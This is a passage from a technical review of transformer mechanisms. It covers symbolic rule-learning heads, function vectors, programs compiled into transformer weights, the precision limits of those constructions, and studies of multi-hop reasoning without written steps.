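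Trained three-layer networks performed as well as the hand-built one. Their attention maps were nearly identical to its maps in the first and third layers and similar in the second. Two-layer networks couldn't solve the task with any combination of heads that D'Angelo and colleagues tried, which is good evidence that the task needs three stages. The evidence that trained networks use this particular algorithm is weaker, because it comes from attention maps and accuracy. When the second layer had only one head, trained networks did better than the hand-built version, using a method that the researchers couldn't interpret. The algorithm also works only if the true lag gets the highest average in the long run. The researchers have proved this only for some cases, including two lags, and checked it numerically for others.

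A network can also choose between whole learning procedures. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) used explicit constructions and experiments to show that one transformer can select an algorithm to suit the examples in its prompt. According to D'Angelo and colleagues, the choices included linear and logistic regression, and regression with different amounts of noise. In one construction, which uses validation, the network runs several procedures on some of the examples and then favours whichever best predicts the rest. This kind of selection can't save computation, because the network has to run all the procedures to compare them.

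Later in 2023, Yadlowsky and colleagues tested transformers' ability to select between families of functions. In their title, *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, they attribute this ability to the mixture of training data and call it narrow.

### Symbol abstraction heads in large language models

A simple task shows how a large model infers a rule and applies it. The prompt "cat dog cat, sun pen sun, key cup" follows the pattern ABA, so the next word is "key". If the examples were "cat dog dog, sun pen pen", the pattern would be ABB and the next word would be "cup". The words are arbitrary, so associations between them don't help predict the next word.

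Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this task in Llama-3-70B, which gave the right answer 95% of the time after two examples. They propose three stages:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* at the third word of each example attend to the earlier word that matches it. They copy that word's place in the example rather than the word itself. This marks the third word as an A or a B.
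2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* at the end of the prompt attend to the third words of the examples and copy the mark. This predicts that the missing word is an A or a B.
3. In later layers, *retrieval heads* look for the word with that role in the unfinished example and copy it. (They share their name with the retrieval heads in long texts, but researchers identify the two by different tests.)

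The main test pairs the prompt above with "dog cat cat, pen sun sun, cup key", which follows ABB but has the same right answer, "key". Yang and colleagues replaced the symbol abstraction heads' output at the third words of the first prompt with their output at the third words of the second. These words are the same in both prompts, and only their roles differ. If the heads' output carries the role, the model should now apply ABB to "key cup" and answer "cup", which is wrong for both prompts. The swaps shifted the model's output towards "cup", as did swaps of the symbolic induction heads' output at the end of the prompt.

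The heads were also necessary. As the researchers removed more heads of any of the three types, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed other heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same effect. The roles aren't completely abstract, though, because the outputs of the first two types of head still contained some information about the particular words.

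The symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that carry function vectors. Across heads, the symbolic induction score had a correlation of 0.82 with the function vector score and 0.13 with the ordinary induction score. In this task, then, a function vector amounts to "the missing word is an A" or "the missing word is a B".

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested this directly in Gemma 2 2B. Given only two words and no examples, the model followed the ABA rule 1% of the time. Adding the ABA function vector at layer 12 raised this to 86%, while random vectors of the same length had no such effect. When Wessel also disabled the retrieval heads, the rate fell to 13%. Disabling the symbolic induction heads instead reduced it only to 65%, and made no difference for the ABB rule. The vector can replace most of what the symbolic induction heads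 do, but it needs working retrieval heads to have much effect. Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25 to get the full effect, so the experiment shows that the later heads respond to this direction but doesn't show that they normally receive such a strong signal.

Here the model chooses an operation by choosing where a later head reads, so this is branching by attention. This can't fully explain antonyms, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer and the model has to produce it from what it has learned.

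Wessel also followed the circuit as the number of examples grew. With one example, Gemma completed only 17% of ABA patterns correctly, but mostly the same heads were already involved. With ten examples, accuracy was 99% and the effects of some heads were up to eight times as large. Inserting the outputs of all three types of head from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. Similarly, inserting the outputs of 16 of the model's 208 heads into a prompt with no examples raised it from 1% to 56%. The prompts shared their last two words, so some of these outputs could have contained the answer. But the retrieval heads' outputs alone raised accuracy only to 18%.

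These results support the view that the operation is already in the weights and that examples strengthen the signal that selects it. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B showed a similar pattern, though the ranking of the most important heads was less stable in Qwen. When the inserted outputs came from a prompt with different words, the symbolic induction heads worked just as well in Llama but only partly worked in Gemma and Qwen.

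### Which training data produce a general rule

None of this explains why training produces such heads. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on the same kind of task, where the prompt gives one example and then two words for the network to complete. Most of the networks were transformers the size of GPT-2 small.

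To check whether a network had a general code for the rule, researchers averaged its activations at the example's third word over many ABA prompts and, separately, over many ABB prompts. Then they took a new ABA prompt, subtracted the ABA average from its activations at that word and added the ABB average. The *flip rate* is how often the network then gave the answer that the opposite rule requires. Because the averages came from prompts with different words, a high flip rate means the code works regardless of the words.

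| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different prompts | near 0% |
| 100,000 or more different prompts | 100% |
| Vocabulary of 50 words | 0% |
| Vocabulary of 100 words, two rules | 5% |
| Vocabulary of 100 words, ten rules | 95% |
| Vocabulary of 500 words or more | close to 100% |

The result for 200 prompts is the least informative because those networks memorised their training data and failed on new prompts. The networks with a vocabulary of 100 words and two rules solved new prompts, but mostly without a general code.

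Li and Webb found the same thing when they restricted each word to one role, so that it appeared only as an A or only as a B during training. Networks still reached nearly perfect accuracy on similar prompts, but the flip rate fell from 98% to near zero. When Li and Webb then reversed the roles, networks with a large vocabulary succeeded, but those with a small vocabulary failed, as we would expect if they had learned which words go where.

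Li and Webb conclude that the diversity of the data, not the architecture, is the main cause of these mechanisms, but the size of the network also mattered. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the standard network had a flip rate of 0% when it first solved the task, while a tiny one with two layers had a flip rate of 96%. They suggest that the tiny network was too small to learn the statistical shortcut. The standard network developed the general code after much more training.

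The trained transformers had symbol abstraction heads, but not the symbolic induction and retrieval heads found in large models. Instead, they seemed to apply the rule by rotating subspaces. At the last position, they kept the two query words in separate subspaces, one for each role. The following layers rotated these subspaces or left them unchanged, depending on the rule, so that the correct word ended up where the output layer would read it.

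Some of the evidence for this comes from probes that Li and Webb trained on one rule and tested on the other. In layers 0 to 4, the probes tracked a word's role perfectly, and from layer 7 onwards they tracked whether the word was the right answer. This shows that the network turns roles into answers in the middle layers, but not that it does so by rotation, because the swaps tested only the code for the rule and not this later step.

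### How much credit attention deserves

Attention is the obvious explanation for abilities like these. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that transformers can be seen as implementing the memory addressing central to symbolic computing, because information at one position can direct attention to another. Yang and colleagues pointed in particular to the way a head matches queries with keys, and to the fact that this matching is separate from the information the head retrieves.

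Li and Webb removed such features one at a time. Transformers that used the same matrix for queries, keys and values still had a flip rate of 100%. Replacing query-key matching with a small learned network lowered the rate only to about 90%. They then trained a network without attention, a stack of feed-forward layers that received the whole prompt as one long vector. Its flip rate was also 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer to solve the task. On a second task, which required linking names to attributes, both networks again reached 100%.

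So a network can learn a general code for a rule without attention, at least on short prompts with a fixed layout. But the two kinds of network may still work differently despite the flip rate of 100%, and Li and Webb leave open how the feed-forward network works. The swap was also less specific in that network. In a transformer, the researchers changed only the vector at the example's third word. The feed-forward network has no separate vector for each word, so they had to change its entire hidden state at every layer. This could have changed the final choice between the two query words directly, without going through a code for the rule.

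The prompts also made attention largely unnecessary, because every prompt had five words and each role was always in the same place. A feed-forward network could therefore learn separate weights for each position. In ordinary text, the example and the question can be almost anywhere, so such a network would have to relearn the same comparison for every arrangement, while an attention head can use the same weights wherever the words are.

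## Programs written directly into transformer weights

People can set a transformer's weights by hand instead of training it. If the resulting network runs a program correctly on every input, this proves that the architecture can combine lookup and branching to run that program, but not that training would find those weights.

### RASP, Tracr and Transformer Programs

RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, is a programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Each variable holds one value per token position. Arithmetic works on each position separately, like a feed-forward block, and two further operations together describe an attention head:

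- `select(keys, queries, condition)` compares every key with every query and marks the pairs that meet the condition, like a QK circuit that gives only yes or no.
- `aggregate(selection, values)` gives each position the average of the values it selected, like an OV circuit.

This program reverses a string:

```
opposite = length - 1 - indices
flip = select(indices, opposite, ==)
reversed = aggregate(flip, tokens)
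```

For "abcd", position 0 selects position 3, position 1 selects position 2, and so on. The compiled head has these attention weights:

| Position | a | b | c | d | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | d |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | c |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | b |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a |

Finding the length takes another attention layer. Every position attends equally to all four tokens and averages a flag that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere. The average is 1/4, and its inverse is the length. The program also needs a transformer without a causal mask, because position 0 has to read from position 3.

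Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Researchers know what each head in a compiled model does, so they can use the model to test whether an interpretability method gives correct results. A method that passes may still fail on trained networks, because Tracr by default keeps variables in separate directions of the residual stream, while trained networks often use overlapping ones.

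In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen instead trained a transformer in which each head was restricted to reading a few named variables and attending to a single position. They could then convert the trained network automatically into Python code. The code describes that network exactly, but it gives little information about how an unrestricted transformer would solve the same task.

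A RASP program has a fixed number of steps, just as a network has a fixed number of layers. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) adds loops to the language, which its compiler implements by applying the same layers repeatedly. Loops make it possible to write programs for parity and addition that work on inputs of any length. The other way to repeat a computation is to write its intermediate results as tokens.

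### A memory made of written records

A transformer can simulate a changing memory by writing records, each with an address and a value. To read a memory cell, it attends to the latest record with that cell's address, so a newer record takes the place of an older one without erasing it. The table below shows how such a machine could run the program `b = 8`, `q = b`, `if q > 5: print q`. The cell "line" holds the number of the next instruction.

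| Instruction | What the model looks up | Records it appends |
|---|---|---|
| 1: b = 8 | line → 1 | b: 8, line: 2 |
| 2: q = b | line → 2, b → 8 | q: 8, line: 3 |
| 3: if q > 5, go to 4, else go to 5 | line → 3, q → 8 | line: 4 |
| 4: print q | line → 4, q → 8 | output: 8, line: 5 |
| 5: stop | line → 5 | none |

If b were 3, the third instruction would append "line: 5", and the model would never write the records for the print instruction. Chain of thought therefore lets a transformer skip the steps of an unused branch, although every forward pass still runs all its layers.

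Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, prove that a transformer can run any program this way at a modest cost. Their programs are for a word RAM, an idealized computer that can read or write any memory cell in one step. A cell holds one word of w bits, where w grows with the logarithm of the input length plus the running time. In their simplest construction, each forward pass has four stages:

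1. Attention looks up address 0, which holds the line number.
2. Attention fetches the operands. Every line of the program has its own heads, which all run in parallel, and a feed-forward block keeps only the results for the current line. If an operand's address is itself stored in memory, further layers follow that pointer.
3. A feed-forward block computes the result and the next line number.
4. The model writes one token of the new records.

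A single lookup takes two attention layers because a record is spread over many tokens. The first layer finds the latest record with the right address, and the second moves a fixed distance along the text and collects the bits of the value. Li and colleagues compare this to an induction head.

Because the model writes a record one token at a time, a search for the latest value of a variable could find an unfinished record. For example, if an instruction adds 1 to b, a search for b could find the new record while the model is still writing it. The construction avoids this by computing all the instruction's results at the marker that ends the previous instruction. At each later token, the model attends back to that marker and copies the results from there.

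An instruction that appends K records takes

2Kw + 3K + 1

tokens, since each record has w bits for the address, w bits for the value and three separators, and one marker ends the instruction. With two records and 16-bit words, that makes 71 tokens. Multiplication, division and remainders take about w such rounds each, so their cost grows with w². Over t instructions on an input of length n, the total grows as t·log²(n + t), or as t·log(n + t) for programs without those three operations. The second figure is the best possible apart from a constant factor, because merely writing a w-bit word takes a number of tokens proportional to w.

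Earlier proofs simulated a Turing machine, which has to move step by step along a tape to reach a memory cell, so the number of tokens could grow with the square of the number of instructions. Sorting 1,000 items takes roughly 10,000 instructions. At 71 tokens per instruction, that is 710,000 tokens, compared with 100 million under quadratic growth, ignoring constant factors.

Constructions for particular algorithms can be much more compact. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (Dutta, Chakrabarty and Das, 2026) constructs decoders with at most two layers for depth-first search and for Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths. At each step, Dijkstra's algorithm chooses the unvisited location with the smallest known distance. An attention head can make this choice in one operation if closer locations get higher scores. The model then writes fewer steps, but the head still has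 to compare all the locations.

### Testing for a missing key

Attention always returns something, so a lookup for an address that has never been written to needs a separate test. In Li and colleagues' simplest construction, a head checks whether a matching record exists. If it doesn't, a feed-forward block supplies the cell's initial value, which is usually zero.

Another version of the construction builds the test out of attention scores. It represents each address v as a vector of length 1:

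φ(v) = (v, 1, −v, −1) / √(2(v² + 1))

The dot product of two such vectors is exactly 1 if the addresses are equal and at most 1 − δ if they differ, where δ depends on the largest possible address. The lookup then takes two steps:

1. A head retrieves the record that matches best, including its address.
2. A second head compares the retrieved address with the one requested. It chooses between the retrieved value and a fixed anchor, such as the start token, which always scores 1 − δ/2 and has the value zero.

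The model keeps the retrieved value if its address is correct, which gives a score of 1. A wrong address scores at most 1 − δ, which is less than the anchor's score, so the model returns zero instead. The anchor acts as a threshold, like the attention sinks in trained models. A result of zero is still ambiguous, because a cell that contains zero gives the same value as an unwritten one. This works for a computer whose memory starts at zero, but a program that depends on whether a key exists must also keep the outcome of the address test.

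*Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) builds the test for a match into attention itself. Queries and keys consist only of 1s and −1s, and a query attends to the latest earlier key that matches it exactly. If no key matches, the head returns zero. If a designer adds a component that is always 1 to every stored value, a 0 in that component of the output clearly signals "not found". This wouldn't work in softmax attention, because the average of these components would be 1 whether or not a key matched.

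When attention requires an exact match, a computer can also store the keys and values in a dictionary, where a new value for an existing key replaces the old one, so the work per token doesn't depend on the length of the text. Brösamle proves that transformers with this attention can simulate word RAMs and that word RAMs can simulate them just as efficiently, up to factors that depend on the word size and the size of the program or network.

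### Looped transformers

A looped transformer can repeat a computation without writing tokens, by passing its vectors through the same layers again. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) uses such a loop to build a general computer with hand-written weights. The transformer's input contains both the instructions and the memory. Each run through its ten layers executes one instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a given line if the result is zero or negative. This one kind of instruction is enough to express any program.

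Turkcan (2026), in *Loom*, reduced the design to eight layers and extended it to 22 kinds of instruction. The default version has 4.7 million parameters, 99.9% of them zero. Its state is a table with 1,024 columns, each of which holds an instruction, a memory cell or temporary results. There is no causal mask, and the network can overwrite memory cells. The eight layers have these functions:

| Layer | Function |
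|---|---|
| 1 | fetches the instruction at the current line number |
| 2 | fetches the operands and prepares them |
| 3 | follows pointers |
| 4 | subtracts |
| 5 | writes the result to memory |
| 6 | checks the jump condition and adds 1 to the line number |
| 7 | chooses between the jump target and the next line |
| 8 | corrects small numerical errors |

An attention head in layer 3 follows, or dereferences, a pointer by using the number stored in one cell as its query and fetching the contents of the cell with that address.

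Layer 2 changes the operands so that a single subtraction gives the right result, and the network doesn't need to compute 22 results and select one. To add c to b, it prepares b − (−c), and to copy c, it prepares c − 0. A network can therefore branch by changing the inputs of a fixed operation, as well as by suppressing a result or changing where a head reads. For jumps, the network computes both possible line numbers and selects one, but the next pass fetches only the instruction at that line.

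Turkcan also wrote a compiler that translates a subset of C into these instructions. The transformer gave the same results as an ordinary interpreter on all the programs tested, including a 9×9 Sudoku solver with 284 instructions. Before Turkcan added an instruction for writing through a pointer, the solver needed 1,085 instructions, because it had to test every possible array position separately.

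Lookup by content is less reliable than lookup by address in this design. One instruction searches memory for a given value and returns its location. If the value is missing, the search returns the nearest match or a mixture of near matches. If the value occurs twice, it returns the average of the two addresses, which may not be a valid address. The compiler assumes neither problem occurs and doesn't check for them.

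Loom's loop has a fixed memory and does the same amount of computation at each step, however long a program runs, but the default version has only 64 eight-bit memory cells for data. A chain of thought can grow with the computation, but ordinary attention then has to search an ever longer text.

### Percepta's executor

Percepta, a company that builds AI systems for institutions, addressed how much computation it takes to search a long text. Percepta's *Field Notes* (2026) describe the result as a computer inside a transformer that runs C programs for millions of steps. Tzamos (2026) explains in *Can LLMs Be Computers?* that the transformer has seven layers and contains an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set to which C can be compiled. The transformer receives the program as tokens and writes a record of the execution, using at most five tokens per instruction.

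Each of its heads uses queries and keys with only two dimensions. To store something at index j, a head can use the key (2j, −j²), and to look up index i, the query (i, 1). (A copy of the article online omits the minus sign, without which the largest index would always win.) The score is

(i, 1) · (2j, −j²) = 2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

which is highest when j equals i. Two dimensions are therefore enough to tell any number of addresses apart, provided the arithmetic is exact. If the program writes to the same index twice, the two keys are identical, so the lookup also needs a way to favor the later record.

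Two-dimensional keys are points in a plane, and a query is a direction. The best match is the point furthest in that direction, which is always on the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would form around all the points. With a suitable data structure, a search can find this point by repeatedly narrowing the section of the hull that could contain it. With a million stored keys, this takes on the order of 20 comparisons instead of a million.

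Heads can also compute sums. If a head attends equally to all earlier tokens, it returns their average, and multiplying that by the number of tokens gives the sum. The transformer uses these sums to track the current instruction and the number of values on the stack, the list from which WebAssembly takes its operands.

The article reports that the model generates over 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. It says at one point that the model "learns" the interpreter, but it also says Percepta built a compiler to generate the weights. Percepta's code page describes the project as compiling programs directly into transformer weights. The interpreter and its lookups are therefore built in, and the model gets 100% accuracy on Sudoku because the compiled solver is correct. Tzamos says it is an open question how capable large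 models with two-dimensional heads become through training.

### What the proofs assume

Most of these constructions use *hard attention*, where a head reads only from the position with the highest score. Softmax also gives weight to the other positions, and the score gap needed to suppress them grows with the length of the text. In Percepta's lookup, the neighboring indexes score only 1 less than the right one. With ordinary softmax and one record per index, the head would return a mixture of values, with about 56% of the weight on the right record and about 21% on each neighbor.

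Softmax gives every address some weight, but larger scores can make the weight on wrong addresses negligible when the number of addresses is limited. Loom uses softmax with ten-bit addresses made of 1s and −1s, so an address with one wrong bit scores 2 less than the right one. Loom multiplies all scores by 10, which widens the gap to 20 and gives the wrong address about 500 million times less weight than the right one. According to Turkcan, a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues shows that softmax transformers can in principle simulate any Turing machine.

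To read the latest record at an address, a head needs a rule for ties. Li and colleagues argue that their simplest construction can't find the latest match if attention averages over tied positions and numbers have a fixed precision. Later records would need higher scores, and fixed precision sets a minimum size for each increase, so after enough tokens a recent record with the wrong address would outscore an old one with the right address. The construction therefore assumes that a head picks the last of the tied positions.

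Higher precision removes this obstacle because it allows the bonus for later records to be very small, but the precision has to grow with the length of the computation. With the vectors φ(v), address 999 scores only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ below a perfect match for address 1,000. The spacing between 32-bit numbers just below 1 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a head with 32-bit scores couldn't distinguish the two addresses. Percepta's formula has a similar limit. In a lookup of index 5,000, the correct index scores 25,000,000 and index 4,999 scores 24,999,999, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 25,000,000. With 64-bit numbers, this doesn't happen until the indexes are near 95 million.

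The simplest construction avoids high precision by storing each bit of a word separately, but this requires a wider network. It needs one attention head per bit, and each head has to handle positions written in binary, so the total width grows with the square of the logarithm of the length. A longer computation therefore needs a larger network, with new parameters that training on shorter texts would never have adjusted.

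Li and colleagues have two fixed-width versions, both of which modify the ordinary transformer. One passes vectors as well as tokens from each written step to the next, and the other adds a recurrent layer. No one knows whether an ordinary fixed-width transformer can simulate a word RAM this efficiently.

Only some constructions need position codes. Li and colleagues' simplest version uses them to calculate where in a record the value begins. The RASP program for reversing a string also needs them, because without position codes or a causal mask, attention gives the same result at a token regardless of the order of the other tokens. Brösamle's proof doesn't need them, because the rule of reading the latest match already supplies the order. Dutta and colleagues don't use them either.

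All the constructions that write their steps also assume that the model never writes a wrong token. A hand-written network can guarantee this, but a trained one usually can't. If a model wrote each token correctly with 99.999% probability, and errors were independent and never corrected, it would write all 710,000 tokens of the sorting example correctly less than 0.1% of the time.

Training with exact lookups is difficult for another reason. At the start of training, the 64 bits in each query and key are roughly random, so almost no query matches a key and the heads return zero. Brösamle therefore began with a softer form of attention and gradually made it exact. Small models trained this way on eight associations could later recall far more, while a recurrent model with a fixed state failed once there were too many.

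The method worked less well in language models with up to 834 million parameters. The larger models predicted text only about as well as softmax transformers with slightly more than half as many parameters. They recalled information over longer distances than recurrent models of similar size but did worse than softmax transformers. Brösamle calls the training method a first attempt, so these results don't show how well exact lookup could work with better training.

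## How well transformers combine operations they have learned

People who write a transformer's weights by hand choose which operations feed into which others. A trained network has to learn these connections, and the hard part is making connections that training never required. *Composition* here means using the output of one learned operation as the input to another, in a pairing the network didn't see in training. If f gives a film's director and g gives a person's year of birth, the composition g(f(x)) gives the birth year of the film's director.

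A network could give the right year without composing anything if its training data stated the year for that film. Following a chain of variable assignments doesn't test composition either, because every hop repeats the same operation.

A network that divides a task into stages may still be unable to recombine them. In *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, Li and McClelland (2022) trained two-layer transformers to sort items by shape, then color, then texture. The first layer attended mainly to items of the same shape, and the second almost only to the next item in the sorted order. When Li and McClelland trained networks on six related tasks at once, attention heads usually contributed to several tasks. This suggests that the networks shared operations between tasks, but all six tasks were in the training data, so the result doesn't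 show that the networks could combine those operations to do a new task.

### A circuit that applies functions to new symbols

In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) tested a small network on combinations of colors and functions that were absent from training, and traced how it handles them. In one prompt, A is red, B is blue, D is pink, and "B S D" gives "pink blue pink". The network must then complete "A S B". The function S gives the color of the third symbol, then the first, then the third again, so the answer is "blue red blue". The colors and functions change from prompt to prompt.

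The network has a two-layer encoder, which reads the whole prompt without a causal mask, and a two-layer decoder, which writes the answer one color at a time. After training on 10,000 prompts, it answered 94% of 2,000 new ones correctly. Path patching and ablation led the researchers to a circuit with three stages:

1. *Unbind.* In "B S D = pink blue pink", the word "pink" attends to D, the symbol it stands for, and to S. Comparing their positions shows that D is the third symbol. The example now amounts to "third, first, third".
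2. *Rebind.* In the color definitions, A and B attend to their copies in the question and pick up their places there. The colors then copy these places from their symbols, so "red" carries the tag "first" and "blue" carries "third".
3. *Produce.* The decoder attends to the first color in the example and picks up "third". An output head uses this as its query, finds the color tagged "third" and writes "blue". The decoder repeats this for the next color until the example ends.

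In the terms used for lookbacks, the place is both pointer and address, and the color is the payload. To test this, Tang and colleagues swapped the place tags of A and B where the network first picks them up, and kept the output head's queries fixed. The head's attention moved from the right color to the other one, and accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. Shuffling the tags at random had no such systematic effect. Other heads also contribute to the output; accuracy should have fallen much further if this route alone determined the answer. A second network, with three layers in each half and functions of up to five arguments, learned a similar circuit.

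The researchers also trained linear probes to identify the function from the network's activations, and these did no better than chance anywhere in the network. They conclude that the circuit reroutes tokens without encoding what any particular function means. Whether that is right depends on what "means" covers, because a function in this task is only an order of places, and the circuit does read that order from the example, one color at a time. The probe results are evidence against a single vector that holds the whole function, like a function vector, at least in a form that a linear probe can read.

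Whether this counts as composition depends partly on the definition. The network looks up colors and rearranges them in combinations it hasn't seen, which meets the definition above in a limited way. But this is closer to filling in a template with new arguments than to combining arbitrary operations. Each question contains only one function, so the result of one function never becomes the input of another. The circuit also depends on the layout, since writing the question as "S A B" instead of "A S B" reduced accuracy to chance.

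### Recalling two facts in a row

To name the capital of the country where someone was born, a language model has to recall the country and then use it to recall the capital. Researchers call the country the *bridge entity*. Neither fact is in the prompt, so the model has to retrieve both from its weights. If it writes no intermediate steps, it has to do this before it produces the first word of the answer.

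In 2024, Biran and colleagues proposed that models resolve the bridge entity in early layers and recall the second fact in later ones. If the first step finishes too late, the remaining layers may not contain the second fact. Copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gives the model another chance at the second step, corrected many wrong answers.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled out memorized answers by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew.

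In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced a similar asymmetry in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on random facts. They taught it every fact separately but used only some of the facts, the *practiced* ones, in two-hop training questions. The table shows the results on two-hop questions that were not in its training data.

| First fact | Second fact | Result |
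|---|---|---|
| practiced | practiced | perfect, after long training |
| not practiced | practiced | partial improvement, later in training |
| practiced | not practiced | near chance |
| not practiced | not practiced | near chance |

Success therefore depends most on whether the network has already used the second fact as a second step. By layer 5, the vector at the first relation already encoded the bridge entity. Zhang and colleagues replaced this vector with one for the same entity taken from a different fact. This usually made the answer wrong early in training but not later, and the change coincided with the rise in accuracy on new questions. The network had learned to represent an entity the same way regardless of which fact led to it.

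The failures came from the upper layers. When the network answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers retrieve the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. A linear map reproduced this conversion almost perfectly. Training on single facts therefore does not train the upper layers to retrieve those facts, but in a two-hop question they must retrieve the second fact, because the bridge entity becomes available only once processing reaches them. Further training of the upper layers on the unpracticed facts, given as internal vectors instead of words, substantially improved accuracy without any more two-hop training questions.

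This may also explain the result with invented facts, since many real facts probably appeared in more than one role during pretraining. It is less certain how well the layer order describes large models. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether their internal steps line up with the hops in this way, and looks for other mechanisms behind their answers to two- to four-hop questions.

### How many steps recent models manage

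*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the *compositionality gap*, which is how often a model gets a combined question wrong when it can do each step separately. On four tasks, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% in the largest (405 billion). The gap did not shrink between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

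Later models do better, though questions that allow no shortcut remain difficult. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Always guessing the most common answer scores under 5%. The table shows how often the models were right when they had to answer immediately.

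| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

At four hops, every model was at or near chance. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini are with filler, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without filler, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Filler gives a model more positions but no more layers, so the number of layers can't be the only limit on these scores. Greenblatt had no official way to turn off Gemini's written reasoning and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that some reasoning went undetected.

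How well models combine facts depends heavily on whether the facts are in their weights or in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested both cases with questions built from real facts, such as the year in which the director of *Jaws* was born. It excluded chains in which entities two or more steps apart had a direct link. When the facts were only in a model's weights, it used only chains in which the model could recall each fact separately. When the facts were in the prompt, the prompt also contained the facts of 16 decoy chains. The table gives the range across three large open models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron).

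| Where the facts were | Two hops | Six hops |
|---|---|---|
| In the weights only | 37–64% | 2–6% |
| In the prompt only, under invented names | 100% | 4–29% |
| In both | not reported | 36–71% |

The models still got at least 94% right at three hops when the facts were in the prompt, but at most 12% right at four or more hops when the facts were in the weights. This fits the account of Zhang and colleagues, because an attention head in any layer can read a fact in the prompt, whereas a fact in the weights is available only in the layers that store it. The difference also means that results on chains of variable assignments are weak evidence of how well a model combines stored knowledge.

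Two-hop reasoning also appears late in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on a birth-year question that required going through one other person. The models scored at least 99% on the one-hop version. On the two-hop version, most were near random guessing, and only transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, can combine noticeably more steps. Subramani asked it which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Longer versions of the question replaced "Belgrade" with a description, so the model first had to work out which city was meant. The API reported no reasoning tokens for any answer.

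| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| the Danube, whose farthest-downstream capital is Belgrade | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, whose longest river is the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birth city, which is Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two to three. These are informal estimates from 24 prompts, and running one prompt 20 or 50 times measures only how reliably a model answers that question. On a more systematic test of chained lookups, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra made no errors with up to ten hops, while GPT-5.5 scored 63% overall.

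### Adding function vectors together

If a function vector selects one operation, adding two of them might select both. Todd and colleagues tried this in GPT-J with tasks on lists of words. One vector made the model copy the first item, another made it copy the last, and a third made it give the capital of the first. They combined these as

last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy

If each vector is the sum of a part for the place and a part for the operation, the parts for "first" and "copy" cancel out, leaving those for "last" and "capital". The combined vector should then make the model answer "Paris" for a list that ends with France. The table compares the model's accuracy with this vector, with examples in the prompt, and with a vector extracted directly from the combined task.

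| Task | Examples in the prompt | Extracted vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the last country | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalizing the first letter of the last item | 75% | 76% | 95% |

The combined vector did better than the examples on both tasks. GPT-J could therefore carry out both operations together but lacked a clear enough signal to do so.

*AlgoTrace* (Lippl, McGee and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to an algorithm. The prompt gave two paths and a reward for each of several nodes, and the model had to name the end node with the higher reward. The researchers extracted one vector from a task that required finding end nodes and another from a task that required comparing rewards. In Llama-3-8B, adding both vectors when the prompt had no examples brought accuracy close to what the model achieved with examples. Either vector alone also helped. In other models,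 including Phi-4 and several versions of Qwen, adding both vectors worked only in some cases.

Lippl and colleagues also extracted vectors from Phi-4 for single steps that the model writes out when it looks for a short route through several cities. A vector for always going to the nearest city raised the proportion of routes that do so by 56%, and one for proposing routes raised the number of different valid routes by 144%. These are the largest effects across all the layers and strengths they tried. The results show that a vector can make one step more common, while the model still combines steps in the text it writes.

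A plain sum of two operations' vectors can't specify which operation comes first, because addition gives the same result in either order. With "double" and "add 10", for example, 3 becomes 16 if the model doubles first and 26 if it adds first. In the successful cases the order hardly needed specifying, because a model can't name the capital of the last country before it has picked out that country.

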